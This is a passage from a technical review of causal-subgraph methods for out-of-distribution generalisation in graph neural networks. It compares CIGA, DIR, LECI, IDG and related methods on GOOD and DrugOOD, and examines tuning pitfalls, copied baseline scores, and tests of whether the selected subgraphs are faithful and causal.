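Yin and colleagues also reject the assumption that the spurious part cannot predict the target. Molecular weight, for example, correlates with toxicity without causing it. They therefore train both parts to predict the target, with the objective

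$$-I(G_c;Y) + \alpha\, I(G_c;G) - \beta\, I(G_s;Y)$$

If the target has Gaussian noise of fixed size, maximising the mutual information between a part and the target amounts to minimising squared error. They also replace $I(G_c;G)$ with an upper bound based on the length of the causal vector. The practical loss is then

$$\text{MSE}_c + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z_c \rVert^2 + \beta\,\text{MSE}_s$$

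where $\text{MSE}_c$ and $\text{MSE}_s$ are the mean squared errors of the predictions from the two parts. This loss does not determine which part is causal. If $\beta$ is below 1 and the $\alpha$ term is small, it favours putting the better predictor in the causal branch, which is wrong whenever the spurious part is the stronger cue.

Yin and colleagues replace the class-based intervention with a second loss. They add the spurious vector of a random graph $j$ to the causal vector of graph $i$. The mixed vector and the vector of the whole graph $i$ form a positive pair, and other graphs serve as negatives. This loss requires no labels because each graph only has to match a mixed version of itself.

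The loss therefore rewards any information in the causal vector that helps recognise graph $i$. A functional group shared by many molecules may identify a molecule less well than an unusual scaffold, so this objective could favour the scaffold even if the scaffold has no effect on the target. Only the prediction loss links the causal vector to the target, and spurious cues that predict the target in the training data can lower that loss too.

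## Accuracy under distribution shift compared with ordinary training

A method that finds the causal part of a graph should lose less accuracy than ordinary training when the spurious part changes. The papers that introduce these methods usually report this result. When other researchers rerun the methods, the gains often shrink, and some methods are much less accurate than ordinary training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers create the shift and choose the final model.

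### How GOOD and DrugOOD create a shift

GOOD contains 11 datasets, which Gui and colleagues divide by attributes that should not determine the label, such as a molecule's scaffold or its number of atoms. For a covariate split, they sort the graphs by the attribute and use separate ranges for training, validation and testing. For a concept split, the same attribute values occur in all three sets but go with different labels. With real data, they create the concept split by including each graph in a set with a probability that depends on its attribute and label.

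The GOOD-HIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication. In the scaffold split, the 4,108 test molecules have different scaffolds from the 24,682 training molecules. In the size split, the training molecules have 17 to 222 atoms, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), and the test molecules are smaller. The GOOD-SST2 task is to classify sentences, represented as graphs of words, as positive or negative. Its test graphs are larger than its training graphs, with 15 to 56 nodes compared with 1 to 7.

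*DrugOOD* (2022) covers how strongly molecules bind to proteins and splits its data by assay, scaffold, size, protein or protein family. Most papers use its data on IC50, the concentration of a substance that halves a target's activity. In the assay split, the 34,179 training examples and 19,032 test examples come from different assays.

Real molecules do not fit neatly into these categories. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD can produce its shifts properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features. Gui and colleagues acknowledge in the LECI paper that GOOD's covariate splits can contain additional spurious correlations. The covariate diagram therefore may not apply to a covariate split of real molecules.

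### Reference scores, validation data and tuning

Accuracy under shift means little without a reference score on unshifted data. Gui and colleagues hold back some graphs from the training distribution to provide that score. They also keep two validation sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution that differs from the test distribution. The table gives their results for ordinary training, averaged over ten runs, as AUC in per cent for HIV and accuracy for the other datasets.

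| Split | No shift | Shifted test, ordinary validation | Shifted test, shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold | 82.79 | 68.86 | 69.58 |
| HIV, size | 83.72 | 58.41 | 59.94 |
| SST2, length | 89.82 | 77.76 | 81.30 |
| Motif, base | 92.60 | 69.97 | 68.66 |
| HIV, size (concept) | 88.05 | 44.75 | 63.26 |

The validation set determines which version of the network the researcher keeps. In the last row, changing the validation set alone raises the score of ordinary training from worse than guessing to 63.26%. Using shifted validation data is legitimate if a practitioner would also have such data, but then ordinary training must use them too. The reference score is only a rough ceiling, since small molecules or long sentences may be harder to classify even without a shift.

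Unequal tuning is harder to spot. For their LECI experiments, Gui and colleagues list four values of one setting for IRM, 16 combinations of settings for DIR and 64 for CIGA. Ordinary training has no such method-specific settings. If 64 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest test score would exceed the average by more than two points. Choosing settings on separate validation data removes most of this advantage. A fairer comparison would also tune weight decay, dropout and network size for ordinary training over the same number of trials, then retrain every chosen model with new random seeds.

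Three runs are often too few to estimate accuracy precisely. In the LECI experiments, the accuracy of ordinary training on GOOD-Motif's base split has a standard deviation of 11 points, so its three-run average has a standard error of more than 6 points.

Baselines can also lack information they need. In the CIGA experiments, Chen and colleagues gave IRM and VREx randomly chosen environments, even on DrugOOD, which has real ones. Random groups have nearly the same distribution, so there are almost no differences between them for an invariance penalty to detect. CIGA's lead over these two methods therefore does not show that it would beat them if they had real environment labels.

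### CIGA and DIR below ordinary training

In the LECI experiments, CIGA and DIR did much worse than ordinary training on GOOD-Motif's base split, where the test graphs have a new type of base. Gui and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings chosen on the test data, which would be cheating in a normal evaluation but shows how accurate each method can be. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

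| Method | Settings chosen on validation data | Settings chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.93 (11.11) | 60.93 (11.11) |
| DANN | 50.62 (4.71) | 72.07 (1.47) |
| DIR | 34.39 (2.02) | 58.49 (18.97) |
| CIGA | 37.81 (2.42) | 67.16 (21.59) |
| LECI | 84.56 (2.22) | 86.97 (4.48) |

In its own paper, CIGA beat ordinary training by nearly 14 points on related graphs with a strong bias. DIR's original paper reported a 6-point gain on graphs of that kind, but Chen and colleagues measured DIR's accuracy at 41.90%, nearly 8 points below the 49.64% from ordinary training.

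Poor tuning explains much of CIGA's failure. Its accuracy rises by 29 points when its settings are chosen using the test graphs. The validation graphs have a different base from the test graphs, and tuning on them evidently led to poor settings. Gui and colleagues partly blame the share of edges that CIGA and DIR keep, a setting for which they tried 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

Unstable training also contributes, mainly in the second column, where a standard deviation of 21.59 points over three runs suggests that even CIGA's best settings sometimes fail. In the first column, the small spread and an average close to the 33% expected from guessing indicate consistent failure.

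A violated assumption is a less convincing explanation for CIGA's results. The motif determines the label here, so graphs with the same label always share a motif but share a base only about a third of the time. CIGA's entropy assumption therefore holds. It also holds for the motif in the FIIF version of the three-diagram dataset from the LECI paper, yet CIGA scored only 39.11% there, compared with 37.22% for ordinary training. With settings chosen on the test data, CIGA scored 72.33% and ordinary training scored 43.00%.

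Assumptions may matter more for DIR. In the GOOD paper, Gui and colleagues point out that DIR recombines existing parts without creating new ones, which does little to prepare it for an unfamiliar base. Their HIV results by size fit this explanation. DIR scored 72.61% against 63.26% for ordinary training under concept shift, but 57.11% against 59.94% under covariate shift. On GOOD-Motif, however, DIR scored lower than ordinary training under concept shift too (72.14% against 81.44%). The same paper gives DIR 61.50% on the covariate base split, 27 points more than in the LECI experiments. With a gap this large between two evaluations led by the same researchers, neither score is a good guide to the method.

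DIR failed even more clearly in the DisC experiments. On ten-class coloured digits, Fan and colleagues measured accuracies of 9.98%, 9.96% and 10.03% at the three bias levels over four runs, far below the plain GCN at the lowest bias. They attribute this to DIR's cross-entropy loss, which they consider too weak to capture a severe bias, and to its fixed share of edges. A network would score about 10% on these test graphs whether it relied only on colour or had learned nothing.

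Results on GOOD's own coloured digits help to distinguish these explanations. On graphs without a shift, DIR reached only 31.09% accuracy, compared with 77.96% for ordinary training. Relying on a shortcut would not lower accuracy on the training distribution, so failed training is more likely, at least on that dataset. DIR can learn digit graphs, as it did in Miao and colleagues' test on uncoloured ones.

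### Baseline scores that pass from paper to paper

Several papers appear to reuse earlier scores instead of rerunning the methods, which can spread mistakes. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lists 67.81% for CIGA and 64.39% for DIR on GOOD-Motif's base split. Both numbers differ from those in the LECI paper only in the first digit, while the scores for ordinary training, IRM, VREx, Coral and GSAT are identical. In the LECI paper, CIGA and DIR score more than 20 points below ordinary training, but with the changed digits they score above it.

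Other entries are similarly doubtful. The entry for ordinary training on the size split is 46.63%, but the LECI paper gives 56.63%. The entries for DisC, 42.23% on the size split and 23.53% on coloured digits, are exactly the scores that the LECI paper gives for a different method, ASAP.

In the same table, DisC does much worse than ordinary training on molecules, with 58.85% against 69.55% on the HIV scaffold split and 61.40% against 70.61% on the DrugOOD assay split. A large loss is plausible because DisC scores each bond from its two end atoms alone and assumes that the easy cue is spurious. But given the table's other entries, these results need an independent check.

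### Gains on molecules and text

The next table shows CIGA's results from its own paper, measured by AUC on DrugOOD and accuracy on the two sentiment datasets. For the last column, Chen and colleagues shuffled all the data before splitting it, which removes the shift.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CIGAv2 | Ordinary training, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD, assay | 71.79 (0.27) | 73.17 (0.39) | 85.56 (1.44) |
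| DrugOOD, scaffold | 68.85 (0.62) | 69.70 (0.27) | 84.71 (1.60) |
| DrugOOD, size | 66.70 (1.08) | 67.78 (0.76) | 85.83 (1.31) |
| Graph-SST5 | 43.89 (1.73) | 45.25 (1.27) | 48.18 (1.00) |
| Twitter | 60.81 (2.05) | 64.45 (1.99) | 64.21 (1.77) |

On Twitter data, CIGA recovers all the accuracy that ordinary training loses under distribution shift. On molecular data, it recovers about a tenth of that loss when the shift is between assays, and about a twentieth when it is between scaffolds or molecule sizes.

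LECI's gains are larger on some datasets. The following scores are from its own paper, with three runs and shifted validation data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CIGA | LECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold | 70.37 (1.19) | 71.47 (1.29) | 74.43 (1.69) |
| HIV, size | 57.31 (1.06) | 62.56 (1.76) | 65.44 (1.78) |
| DrugOOD, assay | 72.18 (0.18) | 70.54 (0.59) | 73.45 (0.17) |
| SST2, length | 80.41 (0.69) | 81.20 (0.75) | 83.44 (0.27) |
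| Twitter, length | 57.04 (1.70) | 57.19 (1.15) | 59.64 (0.15) |

LECI's lead over ordinary training is more than three standard errors on the HIV scaffold split and about nine on the assay split, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. However, LECI has the advantage of environment labels. Gui and colleagues also combined GSAT's edge selector with GIL's invariance penalty, which also needs environment labels. This simpler combination reached 73.20% on the assay split and 60.01% on Twitter, where it beat LECI.

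CIGA's gain on the assay split became a loss in these experiments. The baseline score for ordinary training on this split also differs across the four papers that report it, with 71.79% in the CIGA paper, 72.18% in the LECI paper, 70.61% in the paper by Shen and colleagues, and 71.63% in the paper on IDG, a method from October 2025. This 1.6-point range is larger than CIGA's or LECI's gain, so comparing one paper's new method with another paper's baseline could create or erase a gain of that size.

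The choice of validation data has a similar effect. In the LECI experiments, switching from ordinary to shifted validation data raised the score of ordinary training on the assay split from 70.03% to 72.18%, a larger gain than LECI added. On the HIV size split, the same switch lowered the score of ordinary training from 61.66% to 57.31%. LECI's advantage there is 8 points with shifted validation data and 3 with ordinary data.

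### IDG and other recent methods

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, by Qiu, Zou and colleagues, presents IDG (invariant distribution generalization), which needs no environment labels. IDG is based on the idea that causal subgraphs vary less between environments than spurious ones. It measures this variation using the norm (length) of a graph's vector.

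Qiu and colleagues found that ordinary GNNs produce shorter vectors for shifted test graphs than for training graphs. As they replaced more edges with random ones, the vectors became shorter and accuracy fell. They attribute this to the network's weight matrices, which respond strongly to only a few directions. Only familiar inputs line up with these directions.

IDG scores each edge from its end nodes' vectors, usually keeps the top half, and passes this subgraph $Z$ to a predictor. The edge selector minimises

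$$\text{CE}(\hat Y_Z, Y) - \lambda_1 \ln\lVert H_Z\rVert + \lambda_2 L_{\text{comp}}$$

where $H_Z$ is the predictor's vector for the subgraph and $L_{\text{comp}}$ pushes edge weights towards 0 or 1. The predictor minimises cross-entropy alone. Each epoch first updates the predictor with the selector frozen, then the selector with the predictor frozen.

The argument has a gap, because short vectors mark inputs that the network has not seen, and the network has seen every spurious subgraph in the training data. In the pooled motif-and-base data, the base is the stronger cue, so the predictor may respond more strongly to it than to the motif. The norm term would then favour the base. The supporting theorem does not resolve this problem, because it assumes that changes of environment affect the spurious part more than the causal part.

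IDG's reported score on the HIV scaffold split was 73.24% (0.68), compared with 69.55% (2.39) for ordinary training. On the IC50 assay split, it scored 72.86% (0.54), compared with 71.63% (0.76). Its largest gain on molecules was on the assay split of EC50, a second DrugOOD collection, where it scored 80.54% (0.67), compared with 67.39% (2.90).

An ablation shows that most of these gains do not depend on the norm term. Without it, IDG scored 76.64% on the EC50 assay split, keeping about 70% of the full method's gain over ordinary training. On GOOD-Motif's base split, removing the term lowered accuracy only from 77.83% to 76.12%. Adding it to an ordinary GNN made almost no difference. However, the ablation's figures for the base split do not match the main results, which list IDG at 82.53% instead of 77.83% and ordinary training at 63.80% instead of 53.46%. The main results give 53.46% for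 ordinary training on the size split, so the ablation may have that figure in the wrong column.

Other recent work does not cut out a subgraph. MPHIL, by Shen and colleagues, learns several typical vectors (prototypes) for each class and pulls graphs towards the prototypes of their class. It scored 74.69% (1.77) on the HIV scaffold split, but Shen and colleagues did not compare it with LECI. The LECI paper reports 74.43% on that split and higher accuracy than MPHIL on all three synthetic splits.

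In *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single atom can carry both causal and spurious information, which no choice of edges can separate. Their method generates a new graph with continuous edge weights and new node features. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) instead looks for network weights that can change slightly while barely raising the loss. Its baselines include DIR, GSAT, LECI, iMoLD, EQuAD and LIRS.

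Few evaluations are independent. Xu and colleagues' retest of EQuAD and the LECI comparison each appeared in a paper that introduced a competing method. The original GOOD comparison is more neutral because Gui and colleagues did not propose a method in it. They found that most methods performed about as well as ordinary training. The best results were spread across several methods. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, led on eight of the 34 shifted splits, and VREx led on seven. The comparison predates LECI and most of the other methods that split graphs.

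Results outside graph learning are similar. In *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark for predicting how models will perform on shifted data, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier studies that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. LECI's results on synthetic graphs are an exception if other researchers can reproduce them.

### Higher accuracy without the causal part

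Even a reliable gain does not show that a method has found the causal part of the graph. Many of these methods drop edges, compress vectors or mix parts of different graphs, which can reduce overfitting regardless of which part the mask selects. GREA's gain on randomly split polymers suggests such an effect.

Chen and colleagues tested CIGA on molecules and proteins of different sizes, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On the NCI1 dataset, CIGAv2 scored 0.27 and ordinary training scored 0.15. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, an older method that compares graphs by counting local patterns, scored 0.39 with no objective for separating causal from spurious parts. The kernel is not a general solution, since it scored zero on two of the other three datasets, but its NCI1 result shows that a different bias in the model can matter more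 than a causal objective.

A useful control trains the same network with a random mask that keeps the same share of edges. If this control improves accuracy as much as the full method does, the improvement comes from dropping edges rather than from choosing the right ones to keep.

A second spurious feature can also raise accuracy. Suppose every graph in the motif-and-base example also has a side chain that does not influence the label but matches it in 80% of graphs in environment A, in environment B and at test. A model that switches from the base to the side chain improves from 10% to 80% at test, only 5 points below a model that uses the motif. Environment labels do not reveal the mistake, because the side chain is equally reliable in A and B. Detecting it would require a test set in which the side chain no longer correlates with the label.

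## Testing whether the separated features are causal

A model that relied on the side chain in the last example would do well in every tested environment, although the side chain has no effect on the label. Good accuracy is therefore compatible with three different claims about a feature $F$, such as the contents of a selected subgraph:

- $F$ is predictive across the tested environments if a classifier that uses it does well in each of them.
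- $F$ is invariant if $P^e(Y \mid F)$ is the same in every environment $e$, including those that nobody has tested.
- $F$ is causal under intervention if setting it by hand changes the label, so that $P(Y \mid do(F=f))$ depends on $f$. The symbol $do$ marks a value that someone has set instead of merely observed.

The side chain stops being predictive once chemists attach it to other molecules. A blood marker that every infection raises by the same amount may be invariant across hospitals, yet lowering it with a drug would not cure the infection. A functional group can also be causal without being invariant, for example if it makes molecules active only in assays that contain a certain enzyme. How far invariance and causation differ depends on which environments are included. If one is a hospital whose patients take the drug, the marker is no longer invariant.

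### Overlap with a known causal subgraph

The weakest of the further tests compares a mask with known causal edges. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted edges that belong to the causal subgraph. The AUC over edges, also called ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random causal edge ranks above a random non-causal edge.

Suppose a graph has 20 edges, six of them in a house motif, and the mask ranks the house edges 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th and 12th. Four of the top six edges belong to the house, so precision at 6 is 67%, compared with 30% for a random ranking. There are 6 × 14 = 84 pairs of a house edge and a base edge. The base edge ranks higher in 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 of them, so the AUC is 74/84 = 88%.

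In large graphs, a mask can have a high AUC even when its precision is zero. If a graph has 60 edges and the mask ranks six base edges first and the six house edges next, the AUC is 48/54 = 89% but precision at 6 is zero. A method that kept the top tenth of the edges would give its classifier no house edges. The AUC also depends only on the order of the weights, not their size. A mask that gives every house edge 0.71 and every base edge 0.70 has a perfect AUC, although it passes almost the whole graph to the classifier.

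Both measures need a ground truth. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the edges of the attached motif in synthetic graphs, and the NH2 and NO2 groups in molecules. The chemical groups come from prior knowledge, so a low score can mean that the mask missed them or that the measured label also depends on something else. The paper also runs each method five times and counts how many edges differ between the results, which requires no ground truth. This check detects unstable explanations, but a method that always selects the base instead of the motif would pass.

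Measured recovery is often poor. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) scored nodes instead of edges on uncoloured digit graphs. GSAT ranked the digit's nodes above the background with an AUC of 82.5% and classified 94.7% of the graphs correctly. SMGNN, a method from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), had an AUC of only 43.2%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, but still classified 86.8% correctly. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) measured weighted overlap with the true motif on GOODMotif2, a dataset related to GOOD-Motif, where 1 is a perfect match. CIGA and GSAT both scored about 0.25, but CIGA's accuracy on shifted graphs was 46% and GSAT's was 75%. Methods can thus differ greatly in recovery without a matching difference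 in accuracy, or the reverse. Recovery and accuracy also diverged when Miao and colleagues removed GSAT's information penalty.

### Whether the classifier uses the selected subgraph

Even a mask that matches the motif perfectly shows little about what causes the prediction if the classifier uses information from elsewhere. A selected subgraph $R$ is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph, $C$, does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing $R$ does. An explanation is faithful if it meets both conditions.

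Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested networks that display a subgraph with each prediction. They used three measures:

$$\text{Unf} = 1 - \exp\big(-\text{KL}(p(Y \mid G)\,\|\,p(Y \mid R))\big)$$

$$\text{Fid}^- = \big|\mathbb{1}[\hat y = y] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y^R = y]\big|, \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = \big|\mathbb{1}[\hat y = y] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y^C = y]\big|$$

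Here $\hat y$, $\hat y^R$ and $\hat y^C$ are the predictions from the whole graph, from $R$ alone and from $C$ alone. Low values of Unf and Fid⁻ indicate that $R$ is sufficient, and a high Fid⁺ indicates that it is necessary. Because deleting any part of a graph can disturb a network's prediction, Christiansen and colleagues repeated each measurement with random subgraphs of the same size. The table gives some of their averages over five runs. In the motif data, a house or a five-node cycle determines the label. In the molecular data, the label is whether a compound enters the brain from the blood.

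| Data and network | Accuracy | Fid⁻, displayed | Fid⁻, random | Fid⁺, displayed | Fid⁺, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs, GISST | 98% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Motifs, PIGNN+P | 100% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Motifs, PIGNN+T | 98% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Molecules, GISST | 87% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Molecules, PIGNN+P | 86% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

PIGNN+P classified every motif graph correctly, but the subgraph it displayed was nearly irrelevant to its predictions. Removing that subgraph affected only 1% of the results, while removing a random one affected half. PIGNN compares graphs with learned prototypes and translates the match back into nodes, and Christiansen and colleagues suspect this translation is inexact. GISST weights edges directly, as most splitting methods do, and its subgraphs were more sufficient than random ones on motifs but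 less so on molecules.

The 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues extends these tests to CIGA, LECI and GSAT. It defines sufficiency as an average over changed graphs $G'$ that keep $R$:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\big[d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\, p(\cdot \mid G')\big)\big]$$

where $d$ is a distance between predictions. The result depends on which changes the tester allows. On the training distribution of GOODMotif2, LECI came first when the changes included swapping $C$ for the rest of another graph, with 81 points to GSAT's 78 on a scale where 100 is best. When the changes only deleted edges, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show that a faithfulness score means little without a description of the changes behind it.

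Common measures of necessity also fail to penalise a subgraph for being too large. One of them deletes each edge of $R$ with a fixed probability, so adding irrelevant edges doesn't change how likely the causal edges are to be deleted. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's subgraph from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this measure barely changed, from 18 to 21 points. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, so that adding irrelevant edges makes each causal edge less likely to be deleted. With the same enlargement, that score fell from 54 to 34.

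The unselected part can influence the classifier through soft weights, vectors from the selector's own GNN, a virtual node or a readout that includes nodes outside $R$. Azzolin and colleagues changed LECI to give the unselected part a weight of exactly zero, read out only the selected nodes and drop the virtual node. On digits with new colours, these changes raised accuracy from 26% to 75% and faithfulness, a combined score for sufficiency and necessity, from 48 to 61. On molecules, the same changes lowered LECI's score from 71% to 59%. The masks there had nearly uniform weights, so forcing the selector to choose may have discarded useful information.

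They also prove that a perfect mask does not make a model invariant. If $R$ is not strictly sufficient, some change to $C$ alters the prediction. This breaks invariance only if the change occurs in some environment, since a model could be sensitive to bases that never appear. Across LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets, a combined score for faithfulness and recovery correlated at −0.83 with the gap in likelihood between training and test graphs. Because the score combines the two, the correlation cannot show how much faithfulness contributes on its own.

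A selected substructure is faithful if the model relies on it to make its prediction, whether or not it causes the chemical property being predicted. In the pooled motif-and-base data, a network that selects the base and predicts from it alone is perfectly faithful but scores 10% at test.

### Labels encoded in the choice of subgraph

A selector that takes the whole graph as input can also encode the label in its choice of subgraph. In one dataset from the 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label indicates whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label perfectly from the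 selected node's colour, even though the green and violet nodes both appear in every graph of both classes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such solutions can reach the lowest possible loss in GSAT, CAL and three other methods, if the labels are noise-free and the selector makes hard selections. They then deliberately trained networks to reach such solutions. A GSAT network that displayed uninformative background patches classified 93.8% of digit graphs correctly, compared with 94.7% for an ordinarily trained one. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to display the subgraph people would expect while relying on something else, so a high recovery score does not rule out the problem.

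The theorem shows only that these solutions exist, but some also arose in ordinary training. To find them, Azzolin and colleagues introduce the extension sufficiency test (EST). It keeps the displayed subgraph $R$, deletes various pieces of the rest and runs the selector $e$ and the classifier $g$ again:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

In the colour example, deleting enough blue nodes makes the selector switch from violet to green, which exposes the trick. Tests that only delete edges miss it because the node counts stay the same. On networks with planted explanations of this kind, a random edge-deletion test rejected at most 11% of the explanations, while EST rejected about half with 50 tries per graph.

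The next table shows how often EST rejected the explanations of networks that nobody had manipulated.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0% | 70.2% |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Mutagenic molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Sentiment of sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |

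GSAT passed EST on the digits because it had selected the digit, but it passed on the sentences because it had selected the entire graph, which EST cannot reject. High rejection rates also need careful interpretation, because deleting part of a graph may change the network's prediction simply by making the graph unlike its training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false rejections to miss fewer bad explanations.

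### Probing the two vectors

A method that splits vectors rather than edges has no subgraph to inspect. Researchers can instead train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a known property from frozen vectors. They usually test whether probes can predict the environment from $z_c$ and the label from $z_s$, but it is easy to misread success or failure at either task.

An environment probe can miss the same spurious features as LECI's discriminator. In the motif-and-base example, the probe's accuracy stays at 50% even if $z_c$ contains only the base, unless the probe also receives the label.

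If the type of base is known, a probe can test whether $z_c$ encodes it, but 50% accuracy is the wrong benchmark. A $z_c$ that contains only the motif lets a probe identify the base in 76.3% of pooled training graphs, because the motif and base are both correlated with the label. If the probe also receives the label, the benchmark rises to 87.5%. A $z_c$ that contains only the motif cannot improve on this, so higher accuracy on held-out graphs means that $z_c$ contains information about the base itself.

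Label information in $z_s$ is a fault only under the covariate diagram. Under FIIF and PIIF, a researcher needs to test whether $z_s$ also contains the motif. Accuracy on the pooled data can't be used to detect this, because the best classifier scores 87.5% whether it uses the base alone or the base and the motif together. The cross-entropy differs between the two cases, so a researcher should report a probe's loss as well as its accuracy.

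Probes can also detect information that the model's classifier ignores. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find, but a very flexible probe can memorise its training graphs. Repeating the test with the properties shuffled across graphs shows how much of a probe's training accuracy comes from memorising.

Papers often illustrate separation with t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Fan and colleagues do this for DisC. Two clouds, one for $z_c$ and one for $z_s$, are weak evidence of separation. If $z_s$ were $z_c$ plus a large constant, the plot would show two clouds even though each vector determines the other. Colouring the points by label does not help much, because a $z_c$ computed from the base would also form clusters that match the label in 87.5% of training graphs. Distances between t-SNE clusters also have no reliable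 meaning, and the plot changes with the settings and the random start. Colouring held-out points by the spurious feature, among graphs with the same label, is more informative, but a probe gives the same information as a number.

### Changing one part and keeping the other

Intervening on a graph tests which parts of it the model uses. Replacing the spurious part should leave the prediction unchanged, and replacing the causal part should change it. Both checks are necessary because a network that gives every graph the same label passes the first.

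In a graph with a house motif and a tree base, replacing the tree with a ladder has no effect on a classifier that uses only the motif, while replacing the house with a cycle reverses its prediction. A classifier that uses only the base does the opposite. The best classifier for the pooled data uses both, but the base always determines its predicted label. Replacing the house with a cycle lowers that label's probability from 98% to 55% without changing the label, so a test that records only labels would miss the motif's effect.

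Testing whether the separated features are causal requires editing the input graph and rerunning the whole model. Swapping $z_s$ between graphs, as DisC does in training, is not enough because it leaves $z_c$ unchanged.

Interventions also expose a model that relies on the side chain, because removing the side chain changes its prediction. But a researcher must know the edited graph's true label to conclude that the model is wrong. McCloskey and colleagues knew it because they had written the binding rules. For a real molecule, someone would have to synthesise the edited version and measure it.

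Some methods described as interventional intervene only inside a computer. *CIDER* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), for example, generates new spurious subgraphs and requires the prediction to stay the same. The paper applies this method to gene activity in blood cells from people with COVID-19, influenza or neither. A network of 498 links between genes gave an accuracy of 0.85, and the 30 links that CIDER kept gave 0.82. The smaller network is useful, but the data contain no experiment in which anyone changed a gene. A gene that responds to infection would predict the diagnosis as well as one that influences infection.

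Algorithmic tasks avoid the problem of the unknown label, because a program can compute the right answer after every edit. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, used minimum spanning trees. Such a tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes, and the network must decide for each edge whether it belongs. Dong and Qin made three kinds of edit:

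- Attaching a new subgraph through a single edge never changes the answer for an original edge, because it creates no cycle through the original graph.
- Attaching a subgraph through two edges can create such a cycle. They kept only cases in which exactly one original edge drops out of the tree.
- Lowering the weight of an unused edge far enough brings it into the tree and pushes another edge out. Nothing new is attached.

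They trained a graph transformer, in which every node can exchange information with every other, to ignore single-edge attachments. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, for graphs and attachments of 16 nodes each. "Unwanted changes" are single-edge attachments that changed the prediction for an original edge. The last two columns show how often the network changed its prediction where the correct answer had changed.

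| Training | Unwanted changes | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Augmentation and consistency penalty | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Contrastive loss, low weight | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary, blocks run separately | 0.00 | 98.1 | 99.5 |

Invariance training made the network less sensitive to attached material in general, including material that mattered. Accuracy on unedited graphs hardly changed, and a tester who used only the weight edit would not have detected the loss. Dong and Qin avoided this loss by dividing each graph into blocks (pieces that stay connected after the removal of any one node) and running the ordinarily trained network on each block separately. The unwanted changes disappeared, and the network still responded to the material that mattered.

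The lesson of this experiment applies to DIR, CAL, GREA and DisC, which all train by recombining parts, even though the experiment did not involve causal and spurious subgraphs. A model that has learned to ignore swapped-in scaffolds may also ignore a swapped-in functional group. The test for the causal part should therefore use the same kind of edit as training. For a molecule, the test should attach a causal group at the position where training exchanged spurious ones, and also alter an atom inside the original group.

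### Training a new network on the selected nodes

Where nobody can measure edited molecules, a researcher can ask whether a selected subgraph helps a second network generalise. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at nodes outside the explanation, which discourages it from relying on them. Their Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain on shifted data:

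$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

If balanced accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, the score is 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four types of GNN and eight explanation methods. They created distribution shifts by training on one quarter of the range of a property, such as molecular weight, and testing on the other quarters. They conclude that the score ranks explanation methods by how well they capture causal substructures.

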